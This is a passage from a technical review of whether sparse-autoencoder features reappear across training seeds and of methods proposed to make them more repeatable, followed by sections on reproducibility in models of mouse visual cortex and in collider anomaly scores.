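Peng and colleagues explain this by assuming that representations are sparse combinations of a fixed set of atomic features. They prove that a well-trained dictionary of m features must then contain every atomic feature whose frequency is at least C·T(m), where T(m) is the combined frequency of all atomic features beyond the m most common and C is a constant that does not depend on m. Two well-trained runs must therefore share these common features but can differ on rarer ones. The theorem does not cover the plane example, because it requires any small group of features to be linearly independent,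 and three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

Another possible cause is the amount of training each feature received. All the dictionaries trained for the same number of steps, so the average feature in the largest one had 32 times fewer active examples to learn from than in the smallest (see the last column of the table, k divided by the dictionary size). Some features might return more reliably after longer training. The change in k from 32 to 64 may also have contributed.

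Many features also reappeared in larger dictionaries. Of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features, 73 per cent had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Matching by activations instead lowered the figure to 60 per cent. Two features can have similar directions but be active on different words. In a dictionary of 2,048 features, a direction for words beginning with "a" was very close to the corresponding direction in the largest dictionary, but the feature was active on only 24 per cent of words beginning with "ab", compared with 95 per cent in the largest dictionary. In the smaller dictionary, a separate feature for "ab" was active on most of those words instead.

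Adding features to an autoencoder can lower or raise the share that are unstable. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share fell from 22 to 9 per cent at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6 to 47 per cent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

### Why the published percentages differ

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that often fewer than half of features stay the same across seeds. Individual results range from 3 to 92 per cent, partly because the studies measured different things. All figures below use a cosine threshold of 0.7.

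| Study | Model and dictionary size | Where a feature has to match | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | One other run, encoder and decoder | 42 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,072 | One other run, encoder and decoder | 30 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | One other run, on average | 75 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | At least 95% of 95 other runs | 52 |
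| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192, k = 64 | Both of two other runs | 64 |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192, k = 256 | Both of two other runs | 3 |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings, 512 | One other run | 92 |

The two figures for GPT-2 come from the same dictionaries and differ only in how many runs a feature has to match. The two for Pythia-70M differ only in k. At k = 256, only 21 per cent of the features were active often enough to analyse, and about 16 per cent of those were stable. The models, layers and amounts of training also vary between studies, so the table cannot show how much each factor contributes.

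When training is short, the share of features counted as matching can depend heavily on the similarity threshold. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner for 67 per cent of features, but only 2 per cent also had both cosine similarities above 0.7. After 50 million tokens, the figures were 83 and 29 per cent. Agreement on a partner is weak evidence that two features are alike, since one such pair joined a feature for medical words to one for mathematical expressions and code.

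These results measure the effect of training data and may not measure the effect of the seed. In two of the three matched pairs the paper prints, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. The results do show that reconstruction becomes accurate before features become repeatable. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 17 per cent of features passed the strict test.

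Most of the seed experiments on language models also kept the data order fixed. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes features easier to match, so two laboratories using different data could expect less agreement.

### Dispensable features or a missing basis

Unstable features may be dispensable for average performance on ordinary text. The masking test supports this, as does the tendency of these features to respond to rare fragments of words. But a feature active on one token in 10,000 could be essential for those tokens and still hardly affect the overall error, so researchers looking for an unusual behaviour can't discard a feature just because it is unstable.

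Some evidence also suggests that unstable directions are useful in training. When Gerasimov and colleagues initialised a dictionary with repeatable features pooled from many runs (a remedy covered in the next section) and trained it further, some of the features drifted towards directions with lower reappearance rates.

Unstable features may instead reflect real structure that has no preferred basis. The recurring subspace and the classifier that transfers between runs support this reading, since we would not expect either if the features were pure noise. The evidence that the features are different bases of one small space is weaker, because the shared region has an effective rank of 450 to 500 and could contain many small ambiguous subspaces, rare features that training has not settled, or both.

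The two readings are compatible. If representations vary little in some region, errors there add little to the loss. Training then only weakly favours any one basis, and removing the features has little effect. This seems the most likely explanation for much of the instability in GPT-2, although rarity probably matters more in very large dictionaries like those of Peng and colleagues.

A feature that returns under every seed can still be a poor measure of its concept. Barez and colleagues describe absorption, a known fault in which a feature for words beginning with "s" does not activate on "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. Training for sparsity favours this because one active feature replaces two, so many seeds could produce the same gap.

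For unstable features, a researcher may get a more repeatable reading from the subspace than from any single activation. In the plane example, the two runs assign different activations to every input, but both give the same value for how much of a representation lies in the plane. That value can show that something in the subspace is active, but not which concept.

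## Training changes that make sparse-autoencoder features more repeatable

Longer training makes many features more repeatable, but it cannot make all of them repeatable. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features, apart from their order, if several conditions hold, including that one dictionary has a lower loss than all others. The plane example does not meet this condition, because two dictionaries 60 degrees apart have the same loss.

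Several groups have therefore added a term or constraint that narrows the choice of dictionary. Most of these changes could not single out one dictionary in the plane example, because a term computed only from lengths and dot products stays the same when the whole dictionary rotates, and the two losses would remain equal. With such a term, any gain in repeatability has to come from data with some preferred direction, from features that training barely uses, or from the starting weights.

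### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add weight decay to the loss of a TopK dictionary:

‖h − ĥ‖² + μ(‖E‖² + ‖W‖²).

In the linear autoencoders discussed earlier, weight decay fixed how far the encoder stretched each direction. In the sparse autoencoder, the decoder columns already have length 1, so the decoder's ‖W‖² is constant and weight decay affects only the encoder. It mainly removes features. A feature that is rarely among the k largest activations gets little gradient, so weight decay shrinks its encoder weights to zero.

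They measured agreement between seeds in three ways: the average cosine between a feature and its nearest counterpart in another run, the share of features for which that cosine exceeds 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's strict share, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. They also reported results restricted to "alive" features, whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1.

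The penalty can improve one measure while worsening another. On dictionaries for handwritten digits, it raised the strict share among alive features from 1.7 to 22.5 per cent, but the average cosine over all features fell from 0.48 to 0.39. On the language model Pythia-70M, all three measures improved among alive features. The strict share rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent, the average cosine from at most 0.32 to about 0.7, and the share above 0.7 from under 10 per cent to about 50 per cent.

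Much of this improvement comes from having fewer features to match. At k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 features were alive. If 35 per cent of them are shared, that is about 600 shared features, compared with at most 330 without the penalty. The number of shared features may therefore have only doubled, while the percentage of features that are shared rose more than seventeenfold.

The unpenalised dictionaries were also unusually unstable. Lim and colleagues found far more agreement among dictionaries trained without a weight penalty on the same model at k = 64. Those dictionaries were half the size and were trained on a billion tokens, so a smaller dictionary or longer training might improve agreement as much as the penalty does. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary dictionary with about 1,500 features would learn much the same features, but they did not train one.

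In another test, a language model judged whether steering with individual features moved the output towards each feature's described concept. The success rate was 6.3 per cent without the penalty and 13.0 per cent with it. However, the 13.0 per cent figure excludes 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised dictionary because they had no valid description. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 8.0 per cent, which is too close to 6.3 to show a clear benefit.

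### Linking each encoder row to its decoder column

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires e·w = 1 for every feature, where e is the feature's encoder row and w its decoder column. The simplest case, with one feature, no offsets and one nonzero input x, shows why. Perfect reconstruction means x = (e·x)w, so x is a multiple of w, say αw. Substituting this gives αw = α(e·w)w, so e·w = 1.

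To enforce the rule, they train a free vector a and compute the encoder row from it:

e = a + ((1 − a·w)/‖w‖²)w.

Taking the dot product with w gives a·w + 1 − a·w = 1, whatever a is. The method adds no penalty and no setting to tune.

In ordinary dictionaries, e·w is close to 1 for many features and close to 0 for many others. Features with low e·w usually had no close counterpart in a second, larger dictionary. Across features, e·w had a correlation of 0.65 with the cosine similarity to the nearest counterpart.

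In a test with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, aligned dictionaries agreed better across seeds than ordinary ones throughout training, as measured by the average cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest match in the other run. The paper plots this average but doesn't state its final value. Reconstruction was also better than with ordinary training on both language models tested, whereas improving agreement usually makes it worse. A stricter rule that makes e and w identical gave worse reconstruction.

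Brzozowski and Chung attribute the gain in stability to removing a rotational freedom. But rotating e and w together leaves e·w unchanged, so the rule doesn't distinguish between the two dictionaries in the plane. It also fixes only one number per feature, while each encoder row for Gemma has 2,304.

Dead features, which never activate, may be a better explanation. In ordinary ReLU dictionaries of 4,096 features, about 20 per cent were dead, and aligned training reduced that share almost to zero. Dead features learn little from the data, so there is no reason to expect them to match across seeds, yet the average includes them. Comparing only the features that are active in both kinds of dictionary would test this explanation.

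The stability test also used only 50 million tokens, so some of the gain in stability may come from aligned training reaching the same features sooner. Aligned training improved usefulness less consistently than reconstruction. One test of usefulness takes a classifier that predicts professions and switches off features for an irrelevant cue, such as gender. On Gemma, ordinary dictionaries did slightly better on this test when at most about 110 features were active per token, and aligned dictionaries did better when more were active.

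### Building features from the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tie the dictionary to examples. They first run k-means, which sorts representations into clusters, and keep the cluster centres c₁, c₂ and so on. Each feature must then be a weighted average of these centres plus a small correction:

w = Σ aⱼcⱼ + r, with aⱼ ≥ 0, Σ aⱼ = 1 and ‖r‖ ≤ δ.

Training adjusts the weights aⱼ and the correction r but keeps the centres fixed. This is meant to exclude features that point away from the data.

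On the image model DINOv2, features matched one-to-one between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary TopK dictionary. The two dictionaries reconstructed the model's representations almost equally well, explaining 89.3 and 89.5 per cent of the variance.

If the data have mean zero and the cluster centres span the space, however, the constraint limits the lengths of features but not their directions. The centres, weighted by cluster size, average to zero, so the origin lies inside the region they enclose. A short enough vector in any direction therefore fits inside that region, and a larger activation can compensate for the vector's short length.

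Fel and colleagues also prove a bound on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be. If both have n features and are trained on identical data, the bound is 2√n·‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the size of the whole data matrix. Any two dictionaries satisfy this bound if none of their features is longer than the longest data point, so it does not explain why archetypal runs agree.

A separate test used collages of known objects to check whether some feature signalled the presence of each object. Archetypal dictionaries with the correction term averaged 94 per cent accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81 per cent for TopK. This accuracy does not depend on agreement between runs, so the difference could be a real advantage even if the claim about stability is wrong.

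### The dispute over shared starting weights

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), who also proposed aligned training, object in *Ablating Archetypes* that each archetypal feature starts exactly at one cluster centre, with no correction. The k-means step gives the same centres in every run, so the decoders are identical before training begins. The decoders' agreement after training may only show that they did not move far apart.

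To test this, Brzozowski and Chung also started ordinary TopK dictionaries from shared centres. They used images of rabbits for the vision model and Wikipedia text for the language model Pythia-160M. The table shows their distances converted to average cosines after one-to-one matching. R² is the share of variance that the dictionary explains.

| Training | Cosine, vision | R², vision | Cosine, language | R², language |
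|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Runs that shared a starting point agreed more without the archetypal constraint than with it. The constraint is therefore not needed for high agreement, but this result doesn't show whether it would help runs with different starting points.

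As a control, Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal dictionaries with different starting weights on Pythia-160M, giving each run its own random averages of the same centres. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest match in the other run rose from about 0.12 at the start to 0.65 after 50 million tokens, while ordinary dictionaries with random starts reached 0.83. This suggests that the archetypal constraint slows agreement between runs.

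The result is strong evidence against the stability claim for this language model, but it covers only one layer and one group of settings. The constrained dictionaries may also just need longer training. Fel and colleagues made their claim about vision models, and the paper does not report the random-start control for those. A more decisive test would run that control on those models, train for longer, and repeat k-means with a new seed for each run, since another laboratory would have to find its own centres. Fel and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

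Brzozowski and Chung raise a second problem with the cosine. If all representations share a large average component, all the cluster centres point in roughly the same direction, which raises the cosine between them. Subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine between different centres from 0.36 in the language model and 0.30 in the vision model to about zero. Fel and colleagues report standardising their data, which would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. Their own comparisons subtract the mean, so this problem does not affect the argument about shared starts.

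Other evidence on archetypal dictionaries for text is also unfavourable. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from them, and *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they may also lose specific concepts more readily. Suppose a family of K concepts, such as kinds of fruit, shares one direction, and each member adds its own component of length s. When k members are present, a single "fruit" feature gives a lower loss than k separate ones if the penalty for activating a feature exceeds s²k/(k − 1). A rough correction for archetypal dictionaries multiplies this threshold by 1 − k/K. With two of four members present, the threshold falls from 2s² to s², so the general feature replaces the specific ones at a lower penalty. The correction assumes features of length 1 and becomes small for large families.

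A shared start can still be useful to laboratories that want comparable dictionaries. But the resulting agreement comes from that shared choice, as it may in the Gemma Scope collection, and is not evidence that the data favour those features.

### Putting features in order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, fix the order of the features by asking the first ones to reconstruct the input without the later ones. If ĥₗ is the reconstruction from only the first ℓ features, the loss is

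Σₗ pₗ‖h − ĥₗ‖²,

where pₗ is the weight given to each cut-off. An earlier design, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, uses only a few cut-offs, so features between two of them can still swap places.

Fixing the order of the features cannot raise a matching score by itself, because matching ignores order. The loss helps if it also favours some directions over others. For example, a linear autoencoder might have two features and data whose variances are 4 and 1 in two perpendicular directions. Any two independent features in that plane can reconstruct the data perfectly. If the first feature has to reconstruct the data alone, the error is 1 along the high-variance direction, 2.5 at 45 degrees and 4 along the low-variance direction, so training favours the high-variance direction. If the variances are equal, the error is the same in every direction, so the loss does not favour any of them.

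Wang and colleagues prove that the loss recovers the true features of suitable sparse data, from most to least frequent. The theorem needs a further condition, because the loss would put a rare feature with large activations ahead of a common one with small activations if the rare one reduced the error more. In their simulated data, all features had activations of similar size.

Those data had 100 known features in 80 dimensions. Ordered dictionaries had an average matched cosine of 0.66 with one another and 0.81 with the true features. The figures for ordinary dictionaries were 0.57 and 0.48, so they resembled one another more than they resembled the true features. In a second simulation, ordered dictionaries were about as repeatable as the alternatives.

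On Gemma-2 2B, the order of features agreed well between seeds, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. The early features of the ordered dictionaries were more repeatable than those of two Matryoshka variants, but the advantage over one variant held only for the first 1,024 features and was gone by 2,048. Over all 4,096 features, the ordered dictionaries were less repeatable than either variant. They also reconstructed activations slightly less accurately and took more computation to train. The experiments on language models did not include ordinary dictionaries, so they do not show how much ordering improves on standard practice.

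Starting weights also affected how closely features matched. Two ordered dictionaries for Pythia-70M that started from the same weights but trained on different text collections had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between matched features. Wang and colleagues suspect that features later in the order had barely moved from their initial values.

### Giving up some reconstruction

Some changes to the loss make features more stable but reduce the variance the dictionary explains. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2, counting a feature as unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent of other runs. A TopK dictionary with k = 64 explained 89.2 per cent of the variance, and 9.8 per cent of its features were unstable. A ReLU dictionary with the usual sparsity penalty and about as many active features had only 0.3 per cent unstable features but explained 83.3 per cent of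 the variance. A single TopK dictionary trained to work at several values of k had 2.8 per cent unstable features and explained 87.6 per cent of the variance.

JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, had a better balance. It explained 90.2 per cent of the variance with 93 active features per token, and 3.8 per cent of its features were unstable. TopK explained as much with only 80 active features per token, but 11.8 per cent of its features were unstable. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, as earlier studies conflict on whether TopK dictionaries are more or less repeatable than ReLU ones.

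Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight to errors in directions where the representations vary little, since unstable features may lie there. If r is the reconstruction error and Σ the covariance of the representations, the new loss is

rᵀ(Σ + εI)^(−α) r.

With α = 0, this is the ordinary squared error. With α = 1 and a very small ε, an error in a direction with a hundredth of the variance counts a hundred times as much. Increasing α reduced the number of unstable features but greatly lowered the explained variance, because training then focused on directions that barely affect ordinary reconstruction.

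### Pooling features from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this loss by combining dictionaries after training. They went through the features from several runs one at a time and removed near-duplicates by adding a feature to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every feature already there was below 0.7. They then estimated how often each pooled feature appeared across the source runs, built a new dictionary from the 16,384 most frequent, and tuned it on about 2 million tokens, compared with a billion for an ordinary run.

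The pooled dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features, even with a modest number of source runs. A dictionary built from the least frequent features did worse than one trained from random weights for the same 2 million tokens. The pooled dictionary's scores on tests of usefulness stayed roughly the same. Its score on an automatic test of feature descriptions rose from 0.82 to 0.85, and the accuracy of classifiers that use a single feature rose from 0.66 to 0.67. Scores on two tests that switch off features for a chosen concept fell from 0.27 to 0.26 and from 0.11 to 0.09.

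The drift during tuning, mentioned in the previous section, partly undid the selection. In one example, every selected feature had appeared in at least about 30 per cent of runs before tuning, but some fell below that afterwards.

The main drawback of pooling is that it requires training several full dictionaries to obtain one. Because pooling selects features that recur across runs, those features are also likely to get a good reappearance score, which measures how often they occur in ordinary dictionaries. A more independent test would build two pools from separate sets of runs and compare them. Pooling may also discard rare features that matter for unusual inputs.

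Another option, which takes less compute, is to keep one dictionary and flag the features that are unlikely to reappear with another seed. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single run, with an AUC of 0.87 at k = 64. A classifier fitted on one seed worked almost as well on another. Researchers still need several runs to train the classifier, and it cannot add features that the dictionary lacks.

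### What each method fixes and costs

We cannot rank the gains in the table because the studies used different models and measures. Two dictionaries can have the same average cosine but different shares of features above a threshold. If half the features in a dictionary match with a cosine of 1 and half with 0.2, the average is 0.6 and half of them pass a threshold of 0.7. If every feature matches at 0.6, the average is the same but none pass.

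| Method | What it fixes | Reported effect on agreement | Cost or main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty (Jedryszek and Crook) | Removes little-used features | Strict share of alive features: under 2% to about 35% | About 90% of features lost; no test of a smaller ordinary dictionary |
| Aligned training (Brzozowski and Chung) | Encoder–decoder product of each feature | Higher average cosine to nearest feature | Gain may come from fewer dead features |
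| Archetypal features (Fel and colleagues) | Limits features to averages of data clusters, plus a small correction | Matched cosine: 0.54 to 0.93, with a shared start | Slower agreement from random starts and poor reconstruction on text |
| Ordered features (Wang and colleagues) | Order, and some choices of direction | Early features more alike than in Matryoshka dictionaries, but less alike overall | Slightly worse reconstruction; more computation |
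| Reweighted error (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Weight of low-variance directions | Fewer features that almost never return | Much lower explained variance |
| Pooled features (Gerasimov and colleagues) | Selects features that recur across runs | Fewer features that almost never return | Several full training runs; may drop rare features |

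## Scientific models: neuron types in visual cortex and anomaly scores at a collider

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to learn about a language model. Some neuroscientists and physicists take measurements from neural networks to learn about something outside the network, such as the cells of a mouse's brain or collisions between protons. They use the network's predictions only as a means of getting these measurements.

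### Describing each neuron by a vector

Biologists disagree about whether the excitatory neurons in mouse primary visual cortex (V1) form distinct types or vary continuously. One approach is to train a network to predict how each recorded neuron responds to images, then cluster the neurons by the numbers the network learns for each one.

These networks have a core, which all neurons share, and a readout for each neuron. The core is a convolutional network that turns an image s into maps of features. The readout for neuron n learns where in the maps to look, and takes the feature values φₙ(s) at that place. Apart from a final nonlinearity, the predicted response is

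r̂ₙ(s) = wₙ·φₙ(s),

where the weight vector wₙ belongs to neuron n alone. Researchers call wₙ the neuron's embedding.

Training fits the core and the embeddings together, so a gauge transformation can change every embedding without changing any prediction. Redundant features add ambiguity too. If two feature maps are copies of each other, neurons with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) respond identically to every image, but clustering may put them in three different groups.

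Turishcheva, Burg and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility of predictive networks for mouse visual cortex*, measured how much this matters, using recordings from seven mice and three seeds for each model design. Their embeddings had 128 numbers, for 16 features at eight orientations each. Before clustering, they aligned the embeddings so that neurons differing only in preferred orientation could fall into one group. They then compared the runs in three ways:

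- how well the clusters agreed, by the adjusted Rand index
- how strongly the predicted responses correlated
- how closely four tuning indices agreed, such as how much a neuron's response depends on the orientation of a striped pattern.

### The adjusted Rand index

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of neurons. Let T be the number of pairs that share a cluster in both runs, E the value of T expected by chance for clusters of those sizes, and M the average of the two runs' counts of pairs that share a cluster. Then

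ARI = (T − E)/(M − E).

Identical clusterings score 1, and chance agreement scores 0 on average.

Suppose one run divides six neurons into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another divides them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Of the 15 possible pairs, 6 share a cluster in the first run, 7 in the second and 4 in both. By chance, we would expect 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 pairs to share a cluster in both. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is therefore (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32, where 6.5 is the mean of 6 and 7. The index is this low even though only one neuron has moved and the runs agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, because chance accounts for much of that agreement.

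Like a probe, the clustering step has its own seed. When Turishcheva and colleagues repeated k-means on the embeddings of a single trained network, the ARI between runs was sometimes very low. Some of the disagreement between two networks' clusters therefore comes from the clustering step rather than from retraining.

### Penalising the weights neuron by neuron

An L1 penalty adds γΣₙ‖wₙ‖₁ to the loss, where ‖wₙ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights of neuron n. It favours embeddings with few nonzero entries and removes part of the gauge, because the penalty changes when the axes are rotated. For example, turning the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and raises the sum from 1 to 1.41. But if two features are copies of each other, the penalty is the same whether the weights are (1, 0), (0, 1) or (½, ½), since each has a sum of 1.

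The older factorised readout learns a mask over the whole feature map for each neuron and needs a fairly strong L1 penalty to work. The newer Gaussian readout learns a single position for each neuron and usually has little or no penalty. It predicted responses better, but its clusters were less consistent across seeds, whatever the number of clusters.

Adding a strong uniform penalty to the Gaussian readout produced clearer clumps in two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, but it did not improve the ARI, and predictive performance fell to about the level of the older readout. The clumps in any single plot were therefore poor evidence of cell types.

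Turishcheva and colleagues suspected that the older readout did better because its penalty does not bear equally on every neuron. Doubling a neuron's mask and halving its weights leaves its predictions unchanged, so a neuron can lower the penalty on its embedding by enlarging its mask. They gave the Gaussian readout a similar freedom with the adaptive penalty

γ Σₙ βₙ‖wₙ‖₁,

in which training also learns a factor βₙ for each neuron. A log-normal prior keeps these factors near 1, and its width σ controls how far they can stray.

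The paper prints the prior's contribution to the loss as (1/σ²)Σₙ log βₙ. This would fall without limit as βₙ approached zero, so a square is probably missing. A log-normal prior with median 1 contributes (log βₙ)²/(2σ²) + log βₙ for each neuron. Setting the derivative of the two penalties with respect to log βₙ to zero gives

log βₙ = −σ²(1 + γβₙ‖wₙ‖₁).

Neurons with large weights therefore get the smallest factors and the lightest penalty. If γ‖wₙ‖₁ is 10, βₙ is about 0.90 for σ = 0.1 and 0.34 for σ = 0.5. This fits the experiments, in which training weakened the penalty on all neurons at σ = 0.5 but mostly redistributed it among them at σ = 0.1.

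With γ = 10 and σ = 0.1, the clusters agreed better across seeds than with the older readout or the uniform penalties, and predictions were about as accurate as those of the Gaussian readout without a penalty. Agreement was still modest, since the plotted ARI values do not go much above 0.4.

The team also tried to remove redundant features directly by repeatedly deleting the feature channel whose removal hurt prediction least and training the network a little further. They could remove between a third and a half of the channels without losing accuracy. Pruning raised the ARI of models with a uniform penalty, but not of models without one. The L1 penalty may select the feature axes while pruning removes duplicate features.

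### Steadier clusters, less steady tuning

The adaptive penalty improved two of the three measures of agreement and worsened the third. The team measured the tuning indices by showing the models artificial striped patterns, though the models had been trained only on natural images. The table gives the difference in each index between runs, divided by a neuron's typical distance from the population average. Lower is better, and two unrelated sets of normally distributed indices would score about 1.41.

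| Readout | Correlation of predicted responses | Orientation tuning | Phase invariance | Cross-orientation inhibition | Surround suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian, no penalty | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian, uniform penalty (γ = 50) | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Gaussian, adaptive penalty | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

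All four tuning indices became less repeatable with the adaptive penalty. For phase invariance, which measures how little a neuron's response depends on the exact position of the stripes, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.02. If the indices were normally distributed, the correlation between runs would have fallen from about 0.76 to 0.48. Strong uniform penalties also pulled the predicted responses towards their average, which flattened the tuning curves. The older readout is therefore better for studying tuning curves, although the adaptive penalty is better for finding clusters.

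The correlations in the second column are well below 1, so the runs' predictions also differ, and a gauge cannot be the only cause of their disagreement.

### Building clusters into the loss

If V1 neurons do form types, a loss that favours clusters should help to find them. Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, tested this. Their method first trains the network normally for some epochs, then starts a set of cluster centres from k-means and computes qᵢⱼ, the probability that neuron i belongs to cluster j. It also computes a sharpened version,

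pᵢⱼ ∝ qᵢⱼ²/fⱼ, with fⱼ = Σᵢ qᵢⱼ,

and adds λ Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ) to the loss. The division by fⱼ stops large clusters from dominating. For two clusters of equal size, a neuron with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 gets targets of about 0.84 and 0.16, so training pulls it further into the cluster it already leans towards.

This term will sharpen clusters whether or not the neurons have types, so the best check is to test the method on a tissue where biologists already know the types, such as the retina. In one marmoset retina, 145 labelled cells belonged to four types, one of which had only five cells. Across three seeds, the method's clusters had an ARI of 0.96, and they matched the labels almost perfectly. Clustering the embeddings after ordinary training did less well. In a second retina with two clearly separate types, every method reached an ARI of 1, so the extra loss was unnecessary there.

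The retinal labels are not fully independent evidence. They came from clustering cells by their receptive fields and the timing of their responses, some of which were to natural movies like the ones used in training. The team also gave the method the number of types to find.

In mouse V1, where the number of neuron types is unknown, Nellen and colleagues tried 5 to 60 clusters. The new loss doubled the ARI compared with clustering an ordinary model's embeddings. As the loss's strength λ increased, the embeddings formed clearer groups in plots. Beyond a certain strength, however, the loss was creating these groups by erasing real differences between neurons, while prediction worsened and the ARI stopped rising.

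The ARI also had no clear peak at any number of clusters, and the team concluded that V1 neurons probably form a continuum. They were right to look for a peak rather than a high value, because ARI can be high even when there are no types. If neurons were spread evenly along a line, k-means would cut the line into the same equal segments in every run, and the ARI would be close to 1 for any number of clusters. But noisy embeddings could hide a peak, so its absence is weaker evidence for a continuum than it seems. The team also varied the number of clusters on mouse retina, where types are well established, but does not discuss whether a peak appears there. Simulating neurons from a known continuum would also help show how much agreement the loss produces when there are no types.

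With more than 25 clusters, the new method's clusterings of three networks agreed with each other about as well as an ordinary clustering method's did when it was restarted on a single network. The new method's ARI was no higher than that of the 2024 adaptive penalty, but it predicted responses slightly better (a correlation of about 0.395 against 0.381) and did not need the special core or the alignment step.

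Other tests do not rely on agreement between clusters. Arora et al. (2025), in *Know Thyself by Knowing Others*, used labelled neurons to test whether learned representations carry information about a neuron's identity that generalises across animals. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compared V1 models with different visual encoders, using three seeds, and tested their representations on tasks such as judging orientation and motion. Even a perfect functional clustering might not match the types that biologists define by anatomy or genes because, as Braun and colleagues note, biophysical models of neurons can have different structures and nearly identical functions.

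### Scoring unusual collisions

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider can search for unknown particles without specifying them in advance. They train a network to reconstruct ordinary collisions, then score each new collision by how badly the network reconstructs it. In *Learning the Standard Model Manifold*, Patel and Dorigo (2026) trained such a network with six seeds. They used simulated collisions that produce two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, and described each collision x by 14 numbers, including the mass of each jet.

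An encoder turns x into a normal distribution over a vector z of 16 numbers. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from these vectors, and a decoder produces the reconstruction x̂. The anomaly score is ‖x − x̂‖²/σ, where σ measures how much x̂ varies when the encoder draws z repeatedly.

The training loss adds two further terms. The KL term penalises the distance between the encoder's distribution and a standard normal distribution. For a coordinate with mean μ and variance v, it equals ½(μ² + v − log v − 1), which is zero only when μ = 0 and v = 1. The mass term penalises errors in the reconstructed mass, so that the score depends less on mass. Physicists need this because they estimate the background at one mass from collisions at neighbouring masses, and a score that tends to be higher at certain masses can create a false peak in the background.

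The reading that matters to a search is how much the score would improve the chance of a discovery. If a sample contains S signal events and B background events, its significance is roughly S/√B, because a count of B fluctuates by about √B. Keeping only events above a score threshold retains a fraction ε_S of the signal and ε_B of the background, and the significance becomes

ε_S·S/√(ε_B·B) = (ε_S/√ε_B)·S/√B.

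A threshold that keeps 20 per cent of the signal and 1 per cent of the background doubles the significance, since 0.2/√0.01 = 2. Z_eff is the significance at the best threshold. The paper gives no formula for Z_eff and refers to standard approximations like the one used here, so Z_eff is more useful for comparing variants than as an absolute figure.

Patel and Dorigo removed one component at a time. The test signal was a simulated heavy particle called W′. The table gives means and standard deviations over the six seeds.

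| Variant | Z_eff | AUC | Correlation of score with mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.27 ± 0.07 | 0.59 ± 0.03 | −0.10 ± 0.03 |
| No KL term | 2.52 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.02 | −0.07 ± 0.02 |
| No diffusion | 2.36 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.01 | +0.01 ± 0.03 |
| No mass term | 2.69 ± 0.01 | 0.72 ± 0.01 | +0.07 ± 0.01 |

They conclude that both the KL term and diffusion make the detector more reproducible. Their table shows that removing the KL term raised the spread of Z_eff from 0.07 to 0.10, but removing diffusion lowered it to 0.05, which contradicts their conclusion about diffusion.

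### Comparing spreads from six seeds

With six runs and normally distributed values, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a standard deviation is 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate, or about 0.04 to 0.16 for the full model's Z_eff. Two variants' standard deviations differ significantly in a standard F-test at the 5 per cent level only if one is at least 2.7 times the other.

The paper lists the result for every seed, so a reader can run this test. Removing the KL term increased the standard deviation of Z_eff by a factor of 1.4, which gives a p-value of about 0.5. The increase also comes from one run, since leaving out seed 2024 for both variants makes the standard deviations almost equal (0.062 without the KL term and 0.061 with it). Detecting a true factor of 1.4 with 80 per cent probability would require about 70 seeds per variant.

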